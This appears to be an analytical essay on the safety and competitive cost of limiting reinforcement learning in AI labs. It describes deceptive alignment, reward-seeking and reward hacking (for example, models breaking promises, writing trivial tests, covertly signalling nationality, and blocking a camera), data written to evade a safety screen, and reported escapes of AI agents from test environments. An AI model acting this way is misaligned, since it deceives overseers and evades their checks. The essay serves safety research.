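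Cohen and Hutter answer six objections. One, from the AI researcher David Krueger, is that a learner that prefers simple rules might learn "achieve the goal in the best possible way" instead of "achieve the goal as a person would", because the first may be simpler. It would then pursue goals optimally, perhaps by seizing every available resource. Cohen and Hutter reply that a predictor has to fit all its data, and human behaviour is full of shortcuts and errors that an optimal planner would not make. They argue that a model capable enough to take over the world could distinguish human behaviour from optimal planning.

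This reply seems sound for ordinary human data. In one small example, the chess models of Zhang and colleagues beat their weak human demonstrators but fell far short of optimal play, though networks of that size could hardly have computed it anyway.

The objection about deceptive alignment is harder to dismiss. Hubinger and colleagues described this possibility in 2019, and Cohen and Hutter adapt it to imitation:

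1. Training produces a network in which one part predicts what a person would do and another part, a subagent, has goals of its own.
2. The subagent works out that a bad prediction would lead the training process to change the network's parameters, and with them its goals.
3. It therefore lets the accurate predictions through for as long as training lasts.
4. After release, it takes control of the output and acts on its own goals.

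Cohen and Hutter first answer that the subagent has no reason to form the beliefs this plan requires. During training its choices have never visibly affected the outside world, so assuming that nothing exists beyond the current computation works just as well and is simpler. Second, they argue that the subagent's only job during training is to approve the other part's prediction, and "a rock could do that", so parameter updates would tend to replace it with something more useful.

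The first answer is less convincing for a language model than for an abstract predictor. Pretraining text contains many descriptions of how labs train language models, so a model doesn't have to learn these facts from experience. Cohen and Hutter can respond that a predictor may model the world thoroughly without ever modelling its own effect on it. But labs also run these networks as agents, whose outputs have visible effects. The second answer is plausible, but their paper doesn't test it. They concede that it isn't conclusive, because a network may use the same parameters for the subagent and the predictor.

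The argument also covers less than a lab would need. Because it relies on what individual humans have done, it offers little assurance about thousands of fast copies of an imitator working together, or about a model that has pooled the knowledge of many experts. More importantly, Cohen and Hutter's argument applies only to imitators of people. It doesn't cover most of the imitators that matched or beat reinforcement learning in the earlier comparisons, because those had copied models trained with reinforcement learning.

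### Evidence that models learn to please the grader

Reward hacking is more worrying because its effects can spread beyond the tasks on which a model learned it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites several earlier studies, including one by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic from November 2025, in which training on overt reward hacking made models misbehave more on prompts unlike those in training. Developers can reduce this effect, but not eliminate it, by telling the model during training that the exploit is allowed, so that it does not learn to act against their wishes.

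Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied a broader tendency called reward-seeking, in which a model bases its behaviour on its estimate of what the grader rewards. This can happen without cheating. A model may also cheat without being reward-seeking, because it has learned one trick, such as skipping difficult tests, without representing the grader. In one case, a version of OpenAI's o3 answered 4 when asked for a random odd number in a prompt that also contained a stray block of text mentioning a grader that rewarded even numbers.

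When the grader and the user want the same thing, a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave identically. The researchers separated them by changing what the model believed:

1. They wrote about 4,600 synthetic documents, such as news articles and style guides, for each of two beliefs. One set might describe a grader that rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python, and the other might describe users who prefer ordinary loops.
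2. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on both sets, and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and counted how often each used comprehensions.

If G is the grader, D is the other party and f is the feature, the measure is

$$\text{grader gap}=\text{rate}_f(G\text{ wants }f,\ D\text{ does not})-\text{rate}_f(D\text{ wants }f,\ G\text{ does not})$$

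A positive gap means the model tends to side with the grader. The second party is necessary because a model that learns only about the grader's taste may infer that users share it and follow it to please them.

The researchers applied the test to checkpoints from an o3 training run that included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the gap in favour of the grader tended to grow as reinforcement learning went on, while the gaps between other pairs of parties changed little. They then replaced coding style with honesty. In this test the model promises a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then finds that it can't complete the task without it. The table gives the share of attempts in which the model broke its promise:

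| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards completing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint broke its promise at a rate close to 87% before any of this fine-tuning, so the documents did not teach it to be dishonest. They show that its honesty depended heavily on what it thought the grader wanted. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account, reports the same pattern in a second test, which involves falsifying regulatory records.

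They checked the method on models whose leanings they knew. Training the open model gpt-oss-120b to hack its rewards raised its grader gap on one coding feature from 33 to 86 points. They also made three models that each favoured one party, and the test correctly identified that party for each model on short programming tasks. All three were made by supervised fine-tuning, so imitation can also produce a model that tries to please its grader.

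The o3 result comes from one training run and may not generalise. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 and o3 differ in too many ways to explain the different results, but reinforcement learning evidently does not always make a model noticeably more reward-seeking.

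### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

A trait can spread during training even if nobody means to reward it. Suppose a model reasons about its grader in 20% of its attempts, and 60% of those attempts succeed, compared with 40% of the others. If an update makes each kind of attempt more common in proportion to its success rate, the share of attempts that include this reasoning rises from 20% to 27%.

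*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) estimates such changes with an equation from evolutionary biology, the Price equation:

$$\Delta T=\mathrm{Cov}(w,s)+\mathbb{E}[\,w\,\Delta s\,]$$

T is the average level of the trait, s is how strongly a particular attempt shows it, and w is the attempt's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the old one. The first term, selection, is the part of the change that occurs because attempts with the trait become more or less common. In the example, it accounts for all 7 points. The second term matters when the same attempt scores differently after the update, which can happen if researchers measure the trait from the model's internal activations. In one experiment, researchers varied the accuracy of the hints a model received during training and tracked how much incorrect hints influenced its answers.

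*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework predicts that, with the same total computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, led to the same hypothesis. In that model, enough variety in the training tasks can make reward-seeking dominant by the end of training, even if it is very rare at the start.

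A simple calculation shows why. Suppose that at the start a model is 100,000 times as likely to use a trick specific to the task as to reason about what the grader wants. Both always earn the reward, and each reward doubles the weight of the strategy that earned it. A trick gains weight only when its own kind of task comes up, whereas reward-seeking gains weight every time. After 20 rounds of training:

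| Kinds of task | Doublings for each trick | Doublings for reward-seeking | Odds of reward-seeking against a trick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 1 to 100,000 |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 1 to 98 |
| 4 | 5 | 20 | 1 to 3 |
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 5 to 1 |

Training on varied tasks favours both reward-seeking and doing what the user intends over narrow tricks, because both work on every kind of task. Which of the two wins out depends on how likely each was at the start and on the tasks where the grader rewards something the developers did not want, since only reward-seeking collects the full reward on those tasks. A lab with varied tasks and careless graders would therefore be most at risk of training a reward-seeking model.

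### Rewarding steps instead of outcomes

Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed RLHF, would instead draw the line at whether the reward depends on the consequences of carrying out an action. In process-based reinforcement learning it does not, because an overseer scores the proposed action itself, perhaps after reading a justification or a debate about it. On the cookie problem, the overseer would mark down the faulty step "8 / 16" without waiting for the final answer. If an agent proposed a payment, the overseer would score the proposal before any money moved.

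Christiano considers training on judged steps roughly as safe as imitation and more likely to keep a lab competitive. He would prefer a smaller model trained this way to a larger imitator, but would reconsider if evidence showed that training on judged steps made deceptive alignment more likely at the same level of capability. A rule against all reinforcement learning would also still allow reward hacking through other methods, including expert iteration and planning against a learned reward model.

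Process-based rewards remove the incentive to tamper with tests or conceal failures, because the model gains nothing from the result. But the policy still learns to produce whatever the overseer rates highly, even when the rating is mistaken. A model trained to copy the overseer's own work isn't rewarded for exploiting such mistakes. When Stiennon and colleagues optimised too hard against a reward model, their summaries got worse by human standards, and a judge of individual steps can make similar errors.

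Judging an action can also have consequences. If an overseer discusses a plan with a hundred people before scoring it, the plan has already affected those people, and a model could learn to write plans that win them over. Process-based training is therefore as safe as Christiano hopes only if the overseer understands the steps well and the model has little opportunity to influence the judging.

### Whether powerful systems will need reinforcement learning

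The safety researcher Steven Byrnes agrees that reinforcement learning is dangerous but expects powerful AI to require it. His example is an AI that thinks up an innovative business plan, founds the company and builds it up to a billion dollars in annual revenue without human help. No dataset could demonstrate this work, because founders can't write down every thought they have and the plan is meant to be new. Byrnes thinks people can do such work because the brain does a kind of reinforcement learning, marking ideas as promising or not as they occur. If AI can do it only with reinforcement learning, then a safety plan that forbids the method also rules out building such AI.

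In one illustration, Byrnes asked for a program, built without reinforcement learning in a few person-years, that could beat any human at a variant of chess in which rooks and bishops move at most four squares. The illustration did not work, because a programmer could just change the rules in a conventional chess engine from before 2017. Byrnes accepted that this would probably work and suggested a variant of Go instead, which is a better example because conventional search programs were much weaker than professionals at Go.

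The evidence so far supports a weaker claim than Byrnes's. Reinforcement learning was part of the quickest known route to the abilities of recent models, but there may be others. One proposed alternative is to label a large set of recorded attempts as good or bad, train a model to predict the labelled attempts, and then ask it for good ones. This requires recordings of good attempts at the task, which Byrnes thinks will be missing. If a lab produces them by having the model attempt the task and labelling the results, it is again selecting by outcome.

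Even the weaker claim matters for safety research, because the strongest models already learn by reinforcement learning, and a method that makes only pure imitators safe does not protect anyone from those models.

### Hazards of imitation

Imitation has its own dangers, especially when the demonstrator is another model. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues discovered what they called subliminal learning. Students fine-tuned on a teacher's number sequences or code picked up the teacher's traits, even after the data was filtered (summarised in Kim and Choi, 2026, *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*). Earlier work suggests that the two models need the same or a similar starting point for this to happen. A lab that distilled a reward-seeking model into a copy of its own base model might therefore transfer the trait it wanted to avoid, and reading the training examples would not reveal it.

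Filters can also miss data that does harm through its meaning. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026), Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic told Claude to write training data that would pass a safety screen and still make a small model misaligned. With enough practice against the screen, Claude succeeded, mostly by using fiction and role-play. This was a stress test with a deliberate attacker, so it gives little evidence of how often ordinary data causes such harm. Ren and colleagues found a milder, accidental case that is closer to everyday practice, in which copying long maths solutions made a model more likely to talk itself into complying with harmful requests.

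Subliminal transfer can also occur through reinforcement learning. Kim and Choi trained a small student model to write lists of invented words or numbers, using scores from a judge model made to favour one animal. The student received no text from the judge, and the rules for the lists blocked the animals' names. The researchers trained a second copy of the student with a judge that favoured a different animal, then compared the two students' preferences after 80 updates. In 17 of the 46 valid versions of the experiment, they found a statistically reliable shift towards the judge's animal. The shift disappeared when they removed only the difference between the two judges' scores.

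The effects were small, typically changing the relative likelihood of the two animals' names by about 7%, and in most versions they did not visibly change the student's answers. The experiment also used judges that preferred rude, harsh or persuasive answers, and some of those dispositions reached the students' answers. With judges from another model family, the researchers detected no transfer of the animal preferences. In both imitation and process-based reinforcement learning, then, a model can take on hidden traits from the model that teaches or judges it. A lab can reduce this risk by choosing a teacher or judge from an unrelated family.

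### Is less reinforcement learning safer at equal capability?

If a lab trains two copies of a model and gives only one of them reinforcement learning, the other may be safer just because it is less capable. Testing whether reinforcement learning itself adds risk requires comparing equally capable models. A lab that used less reinforcement learning would have to make up the lost capability another way, such as with a larger base model, and a larger model may understand its own situation better. Højmark and colleagues expect such understanding to make reward-seeking easier for a model to discover, even with the same amount of reinforcement learning. Replacing some reinforcement learning with a larger model could therefore make the system safer or more dangerous.

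The effect also depends on what the training rewards. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI rewarded traits such as truthfulness and risk awareness in realistic situations from health, science and education in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (2026). According to OpenAI, the improvements extended beyond those subjects and persisted under adversarial pressure. Samyani and Jozdien reproduced the main results in *Beneficial Trait RL* (2026) with 100 updates of GRPO on the open model GPT-OSS-20B, but got much weaker results on other models. They suspect their training data were not good enough for the newer models, which also had less room to improve. The amount of reinforcement learning is therefore a poor guide to risk unless one also knows what it rewarded and how easy the graders were to exploit.

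The o3 experiment cannot separate the method from capability either, because the late checkpoint had presumably become more capable as well as more reward-seeking. A lab could separate them with distillation:

1. Take an early and a late checkpoint from the same reinforcement learning run.
2. Have the late one write solutions to a wide range of tasks, and remove every solution that games its grader.
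3. Fine-tune the early checkpoint on the rest until it matches the late one on new tasks.
4. Measure the grader gap of all three models, along with how often they hack their rewards and how they behave when they believe nobody is checking.

If the imitator matched the late checkpoint's ability but kept a gap near 16 points, the extra reward-seeking would have come from the training process, and imitation would be a safer way to pass on the ability. If its gap rose towards 78 points, the cause would be something in the solutions or in the ability itself. Subliminal transfer could also raise the gap because the two checkpoints share a starting point, so the lab would have to repeat the experiment with a student from an unrelated model family. The late checkpoint itself learned by reinforcement learning, so the experiment could only show whether imitation passes on its abilities safely, not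 whether a lab could do without reinforcement learning.

Two problems would remain even with perfectly matched models. Some models recognise tests of reward-seeking and choose the answer they think the testers want, so Højmark and colleagues implant beliefs by fine-tuning instead of stating them in the prompt. The most serious failures may also be rare enough for tests to miss. A model that behaves well in 1,000 tests could still misbehave up to 0.3% of the time, which would mean thousands of incidents a day if it handled a few million tasks daily.

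## What a lab would lose by giving up reinforcement learning

A lab deciding today whether to give up reinforcement learning has to weigh an uncertain gain in safety against a loss of competitiveness, which is somewhat easier to estimate. The loss can be measured as capability relative to rivals, or as time at the current pace of progress. Its size depends heavily on what the lab stops doing. A lab that never trains on the results of a model's own attempts could fall behind by a year or more, while one that runs reinforcement learning and then copies the result into a fresh model might lose very little.

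### A rough estimate in months

The estimate below is a back-of-the-envelope calculation from published figures, and the people who published those figures have not endorsed it.

Take a lab that keeps improving its base models but freezes everything it does after pretraining. By Ivanov's regression on open-weight models, progress that doesn't show up in the base model is worth 6.9 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the best open-weight models gain 13.3 points a year in all. Each year the lab therefore falls further behind by

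$$\frac{6.9}{13.3}\times 12\approx 6.2\ \text{months}$$

Ivanov's confidence interval for the ratio runs from 35% to 75%, or about four to nine months.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% speed-up to April 2024. If reinforcement learning caused the whole speed-up, a lab that gave it up would move at 1/1.9 of the frontier's pace and lose 5.7 months a year, which is similar to the earlier figure. The agreement is partly luck, since April 2024 was before the first reasoning models.

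Freezing leaves in place whatever reinforcement learning the lab already does. For the cost of removing it, the best evidence is the jump from GPT-4o to o1 and o3, which had almost the same pretraining loss. The table converts the gaps to months at 16.6 points a year, the rate Ivanov quotes for Epoch AI's frontier trend:

| Gap | On Anthropic's index | In months | On the public index | In months |
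|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to o1 | 15.5 points | 11 | 14.0 points | 10 |
| GPT-4o to o3 | 22 points | 16 | 18.5 points | 13 |
| GPT-4.1 to o3 | – | – | 9.4 points | 7 |

*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) points out that the larger gaps come from Anthropic's own version of the index. The rate comes from the public version, so converting the gaps to months is valid only if the two versions share a scale. They nearly do, since their scores for GPT-4o, GPT-4.5, o1 and o3 differ by about two points at most. But Anthropic's version puts GPT-4o a little lower and o3 a little higher, which widens the gap between them, so the public figures are safer. At the slower rate of 14 points a year, which Epoch AI has also published, every figure in months would be about a fifth higher.

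The last row may be closest to what a lab would lose by giving up only reinforcement learning for long reasoning, because GPT-4.1 came out at the same time as o3 and benefited from OpenAI's other improvements. But GPT-4.1 may also have been trained with some reinforcement learning, or learned from models that were, in which case the estimate of seven months is too low.

These gaps are also out of date. If training after pretraining has kept adding 6.9 points a year since o3's release in April 2025, a lab that returned to GPT-4o's methods in December 2026 would lose another 11 points. Its total loss would be about 30 points on the public index, or nearly two years of progress.

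All of these estimates may be too high, because they include gains from better fine-tuning data and longer thinking, and a lab could keep some of those gains without reinforcement learning.

They may also be too low, because a lab's models help with its research and write some of its training data. METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR thinks that AI's help with research probably accounts for most of the difference. A lab that lost all of that help could lose several more months each year, though its staff could still use rivals' public models to write code. The estimate is also hard to check. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic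 in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

The size of a lead in months also depends on how fast the frontier moves. If it moved twice as fast, o3's lead over GPT-4o on the public index would equal about seven months of progress instead of 13, although a lab without reinforcement learning would still lack the same abilities.

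### No selection by results at all

The strictest rule would forbid reinforcement learning, best-of-n distillation and expert iteration, as well as copying any model trained with any of these methods. A lab under this rule would probably lose more than the table suggests, because GPT-4o was presumably trained with some RLHF.

A lab that gave up reinforcement learning would also need a great many human demonstrations. If an expert's solution to a very hard problem costs $1,000, matching the 800,000 examples that DeepSeek-AI used for distillation would cost $800 million if every problem were that hard. Most of the problems would be much easier, and their solutions cheaper. Copying human solutions can also make a model worse, as it did for Ren and colleagues' models at maths.

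A lab can recover some of the lost reliability at inference time with a sampler like Karan and Du's. The sampler adds computation to every question, and it helps only on problems that the base model already solves fairly often.

### Filtered imitation only

A lab could keep expert iteration, which trains only on successes, and give up the rest of reinforcement learning. In the five direct comparisons by Havrilla and colleagues and Xiong and colleagues, expert iteration produced at least 94% of the gain from full reinforcement learning. If that share held for the 18.5-point gap between GPT-4o and o3, the lab would lose about one point, which is less than a month of progress.

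That extrapolates a long way from maths problems and models of 13 billion parameters or fewer. In one comparison, the successes-only method was falling behind by the end, and frontier runs are far longer. If that method kept only two-thirds of the gain, a lab would lose over six points, or more than four months.

The larger objection is that filtering still selects by outcome, so it keeps attempts that succeeded by cheating, and the lab would gain little safety. The restriction would make sense only for a lab worried about some other feature of reinforcement learning, such as the effect of penalising failures.

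### Rewarding judged steps but not later results

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, describes an experimental version of Paul Christiano's proposal to score actions by an overseer's judgement without waiting for their consequences. The method, called myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, targets multi-step reward hacks, in which an early action sets up a later one.

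In MONA's main example, a model writes tests for a programming task and then writes code that has to pass them. A judge scores the tests for correctness but does not check whether they cover the task. Suppose thorough and trivial tests both earn 0.9 for correctness, and the code then earns 0.6 against the thorough tests and 1.0 against the trivial ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up the rewards, so it favors the trivial tests, which total 1.9 against 1.5 for the thorough ones. MONA doesn't let the second reward influence the first step, so both kinds of test earn 0.9 and training doesn't favor the trivial ones.

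In general, ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA train the action at step i to maximise, respectively,

$$r_i+\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r_j\right]\qquad\text{and}\qquad r^{I}_i+r^{A}_i$$

On the left, r is the reward at each step, and γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. On the right, r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be. A MONA agent can still carry out long plans, but it learns them from the overseer's foresight rather than from seeing which actions worked.

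Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three settings, giving both the same rewards within each:

| Task | What ordinary reinforcement learning learned | What MONA learned |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests, then code that passes them | Correct but simple tests, then poor code that passed them | Code that scored lower in training but higher on good held-out tests |
| Summarise a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the summary | To hint at nationality through the tone of the summary | To decide without nationality, about as well as that allows |
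| Push one box into a hole in a small grid world, watched by a camera | To block the camera and push in two boxes | To push in one box |

The loan task shows how hard such a hack can be to detect. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, and they penalised any mention of it in the summary. The trained model never mentioned it, and a monitor that read the whole summary caught nothing. But when the researchers changed one applicant from Welsh to English, and nothing else, the model described the same income and expenses in a more doubtful tone, and its second step used that tone to reject the loan.

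One variation eliminated nearly all of the method's benefit. The researchers let a frozen copy of the model make the loan decision and used the result as the approval score, instead of asking a judge how useful a summary would be. The hints about nationality came back because the model learned to write summaries that steered the frozen copy. The approval score therefore has to reflect whether a plan looks good to the overseer before its outcome is known. This rules out several popular automatic methods that score each step by running it forward to see how often it ends well.

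MONA does not prevent hacks that fit within one step. In the programming task, the model could still hardcode the answers to the tests. The experiments are also small, with only two steps in each of the two language-model tasks. In the programming task, the researchers told the model that it was a bad programmer so that training would have something to improve.

What a lab would lose depends on how a task divides into steps. Farquhar and colleagues define a step as ending when the model receives a reward or a response from its environment. By that definition, a complete solution to the problem about Beth's cookies is one step, so a lab could still reward it using an answer key. Much of the reinforcement learning on maths and short programming problems could therefore continue. The loss would be in long agent tasks, where a model acts, sees what happens and acts again many times before anyone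 can judge the result.

In those tasks, a MONA agent cannot learn a strategy that works for reasons the overseer fails to see. Farquhar and colleagues say it would be difficult or impossible to reach AlphaGo's 37th move this way, for example. They say MONA can surpass imitation but will, almost by definition, earn less reward than ordinary reinforcement learning. Whether lower reward means lower ability depends on how far the reward can be trusted. When the model could corrupt its own tests, MONA earned less reward but produced better code. In Go, where the rules determine the winner, earning less reward would only mean winning fewer games.

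A lab can also choose a point in between. In the grid world, the researchers let rewards influence actions a few steps earlier and varied the quality of the overseer's foresight. With poor foresight, a completely short-sighted agent often failed the task, but a somewhat longer horizon restored good performance, and the agent still didn't block the camera. The researchers think current systems probably don't need the method and recommend better monitoring first.

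### Copying a rival's model

A lab could give up reinforcement learning and distil models from labs that use it. Judging by the models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a large enough model can come close to its teacher this way with a small fraction of the computation. The main drawback is delay. The lab has to wait for a rival to release its model, then collect that model's answers and train on them. If that takes four months, the lab stays 5.5 points behind at Epoch AI's rate, even if its copy is as good as the original. The released model may also not be the rival's best. Faisal reports that the lowest loss on Anthropic's published curve belongs to a model the company uses only internally.

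A lab that gives up reinforcement learning and instead trains on answers from another developer's model does little for safety in the wider world, because that developer still runs reinforcement learning and the lab's purchases give it a reason to continue. The lab also cannot choose what the teacher model learned to do for reward. It can filter the answers it buys, but it did not see the teacher's training and cannot examine the model.

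### Distilling a lab's own model

Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* proposes that a lab make use of how cheap copying is. It would run reinforcement learning as usual, then treat the trained model as a source of demonstrations:

1. The trained model attempts a large set of tasks, which the developers choose so that it shows its abilities without its bad habits.
2. Automated checks, backed by people for the difficult cases, remove attempts that game the grader.
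3. A fresh copy of the original base model learns to imitate the remaining attempts.
4. The developers test the copy, change the data if they find problems, and repeat.

Filtering could work better at this stage than during reinforcement learning. In the original run, many attempts may involve some cheating and still teach the model something useful, so throwing them out would slow its learning. Training would also push the model toward cheats the filter misses, since those would still earn a reward. Once the model has the abilities, the lab can generate as many clean examples as it likes.

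The lab would lose little competitiveness. If distillation took a tenth as much computation as reinforcement learning, as it did for the Qwen team's student, it would add 10% to the computing bill and delay release somewhat.

It is less clear whether the copy would be safer, and Redwood Research rates the approach as only mildly to moderately promising. A model that was deliberately deceiving its developers could put subtle sabotage into its demonstrations, for instance in alignment research, and no reviewer would notice. Even harmless text might carry enough information about the model that wrote it for the copy to develop the same dispositions. And if training any capable model tended to produce deception, a new copy would end up deceptive too. Distilling into the original base model is the cheapest version of the plan, but it is also the most exposed to the transfer of dispositions through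 harmless text, because subliminal learning is a greater concern when the copy and the trained model share a starting point.

Redwood Research suggests looking for sabotage by questioning the imitating model during training. Early on, the model is too weak to understand subtle sabotage in the demonstrations, and by the end it may have learned to hide it. At some point in between, it may understand the sabotage and still answer honestly when asked about it.

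Distillation cannot prevent accidents during the reinforcement learning run, because the lab still has to do that run. In 2026, several accidents happened before release.

### What pauses and monitoring have cost OpenAI

OpenAI paused AI training for two weeks in August. In July, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and broken into parts of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open models. Separately, OpenAI found that Astra, an unreleased model, might be capable of extremely serious cyberattacks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company's safety policy committed it to stop development at that point, and that it had never before paused development over safety.

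OpenAI kept its largest reinforcement learning run on hold, with no end date, and used smaller runs in the meantime to see how the models behaved. The company says in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gives no total. Two weeks of progress at the frontier's recent pace is worth about 0.6 points on the index, too little to notice in any single model's score. The held run probably matters more than those two weeks. Liu Xiaojie reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, still expected new models soon and said that the slowdown would affect later releases.

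In September OpenAI paused again, this time stopping both training and testing of its most capable models. It was the company's second pause in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that an agent had escaped from a training environment. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that the pause came "at a real competitive cost".

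That statement is hard to assess. OpenAI has an interest in advertising its sacrifices, especially while asking other labs to make the same ones. Some readers quoted by Liu Xiaojie suspected that a lab could also use a safety pause to hide a training run that was going badly, and outsiders would struggle to tell the difference. But the company had commercial reasons not to slow down. Its second-quarter revenue of $6.7 billion, up 18% from the first quarter, had disappointed some investors, while Anthropic's had passed $11.5 billion.

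A lab can keep reinforcement learning and monitor it more closely, which OpenAI says adds overhead of roughly 20% of the computation being monitored. In OpenAI's system, small detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators, which read the model's reasoning and its use of tools. Staff are supposed to pause the work if the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary and they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes.

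With a fixed budget, a 20% monitoring overhead means about 17% fewer attempts. Even if progress after pretraining slowed by the same proportion, which probably overstates the effect, a lab would lose one month of progress a year. Freezing that progress would lose six months. On these numbers, monitoring sacrifices much less progress, but it catches only what the detectors and investigators can recognise. Farquhar and colleagues add that monitoring can backfire if the alarms feed into the reward. In their example, an agent trained to make money starts sending out malicious software, and training against a scanner teaches it to compress the code so that the scanner misses it.

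### Leaders, followers and agreements

A lab that is behind loses less by giving up reinforcement learning, because it has better models to copy and its rivals have already shown which methods work. The leading lab has no stronger model to copy, so without reinforcement learning it can improve only through better base models, human demonstrations or methods nobody has tried. Any lab that relies on copying the leader will also slow down when the leader does.

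A lab that falls behind can recover. Anthropic caught up with OpenAI and took the lead even though, if nostalgebraist is right, it adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later. But Anthropic was progressing slightly faster than OpenAI before either lab sped up, and a slower lab might not have recovered.

A lab would lose less ground by giving up reinforcement learning if its rivals agreed to do the same, because competitiveness is relative. Suppose two equal labs are improving at Ivanov's rates. If one freezes the work it does after pretraining, it ends the year 6.9 points behind the other. If both do, they finish level, each 6.9 points below where it would have been. Neither loses customers to the other, but everyone waits longer for any benefits of the better models. Altman and Brockman use this argument to support shared limits, so that careful labs don't get left behind. Constantin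 points out that they don't say who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

A rule about reinforcement learning would be especially hard to check. Expert iteration can look just like ordinary fine-tuning, so an inspector would need to know where the examples came from and how the lab chose them. Labs are reluctant to show outsiders that kind of detail. Anthropic said it redacted parts of METR's assessment because the information could speed up other developers. Pachocki acknowledged, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, that by publishing OpenAI's pretraining losses he had given competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood.

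Rivals outside the agreement would keep advancing. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China, so an international agreement is probably necessary. A domestic agreement could still give the labs extra time equal to their lead.

So far the labs have mostly acted alone. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. The waiting period slows the use of AI in research, which is the part of the loss in competitiveness that the estimate in months leaves out. Neither step limits reinforcement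 learning itself.

### Limits on pretraining loss

The most detailed proposal for a shared limit would restrict pretraining rather than reinforcement learning. Pachocki wants labs to agree on a pretraining loss that none of them will go below until they get better at understanding and monitoring what models do. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes him as expecting "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. GPT-6.2 Astra is at 0.761. If OpenAI's losses keep falling as fast as they have since February 2026, it will reach that range in about five or six months.

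Reinforcement learning barely changes a model's loss, so a lab could obey a limit on loss and keep improving its models. Kaplan considers this one drawback of the proposal. He points out, Faisal reports, that such a limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, the more capable model. Labs would then have a reason to put more of their effort into reinforcement learning. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) quotes Kaplan's warning that this "may be a more dangerous path".

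Ivanov calculates that if the open-weight results carry over to the leading labs, a cap on pre-training loss could at most halve the speed of progress. The slowdown might be smaller, because his regression describes labs that were free to improve both pre-training and later training, and labs under a cap would shift money and researchers to later training. Larsen, Lifland and Westover think today's base models may already be good enough for later training alone to produce an AI researcher better than any human (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026).

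They support the cap anyway, as a start that labs could add to. Their other main concern is that companies would keep discovering better pretraining methods without using them. If the cap ended, or one company broke it, progress could jump close to where it would have been without the cap. A temporary ban on reinforcement learning would have the same weakness if research on the method continued, but a lab would then also lose less in the long run by complying.

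A cap on loss would be the worst kind of agreement for a lab that wants to avoid reinforcement learning. At Ivanov's rates, such a lab still gains about 6.4 points a year from better base models with its later training frozen. Under the cap it would gain nothing, while its rivals kept improving by 6.9 points a year or more. Kaplan would instead use several measures, including the capability of the finished model. A limit on capability would treat both stages of training alike. A lab could approach the limit with a larger base model and less reinforcement learning, and once its rivals had reached it, the lab would fall no further behind.
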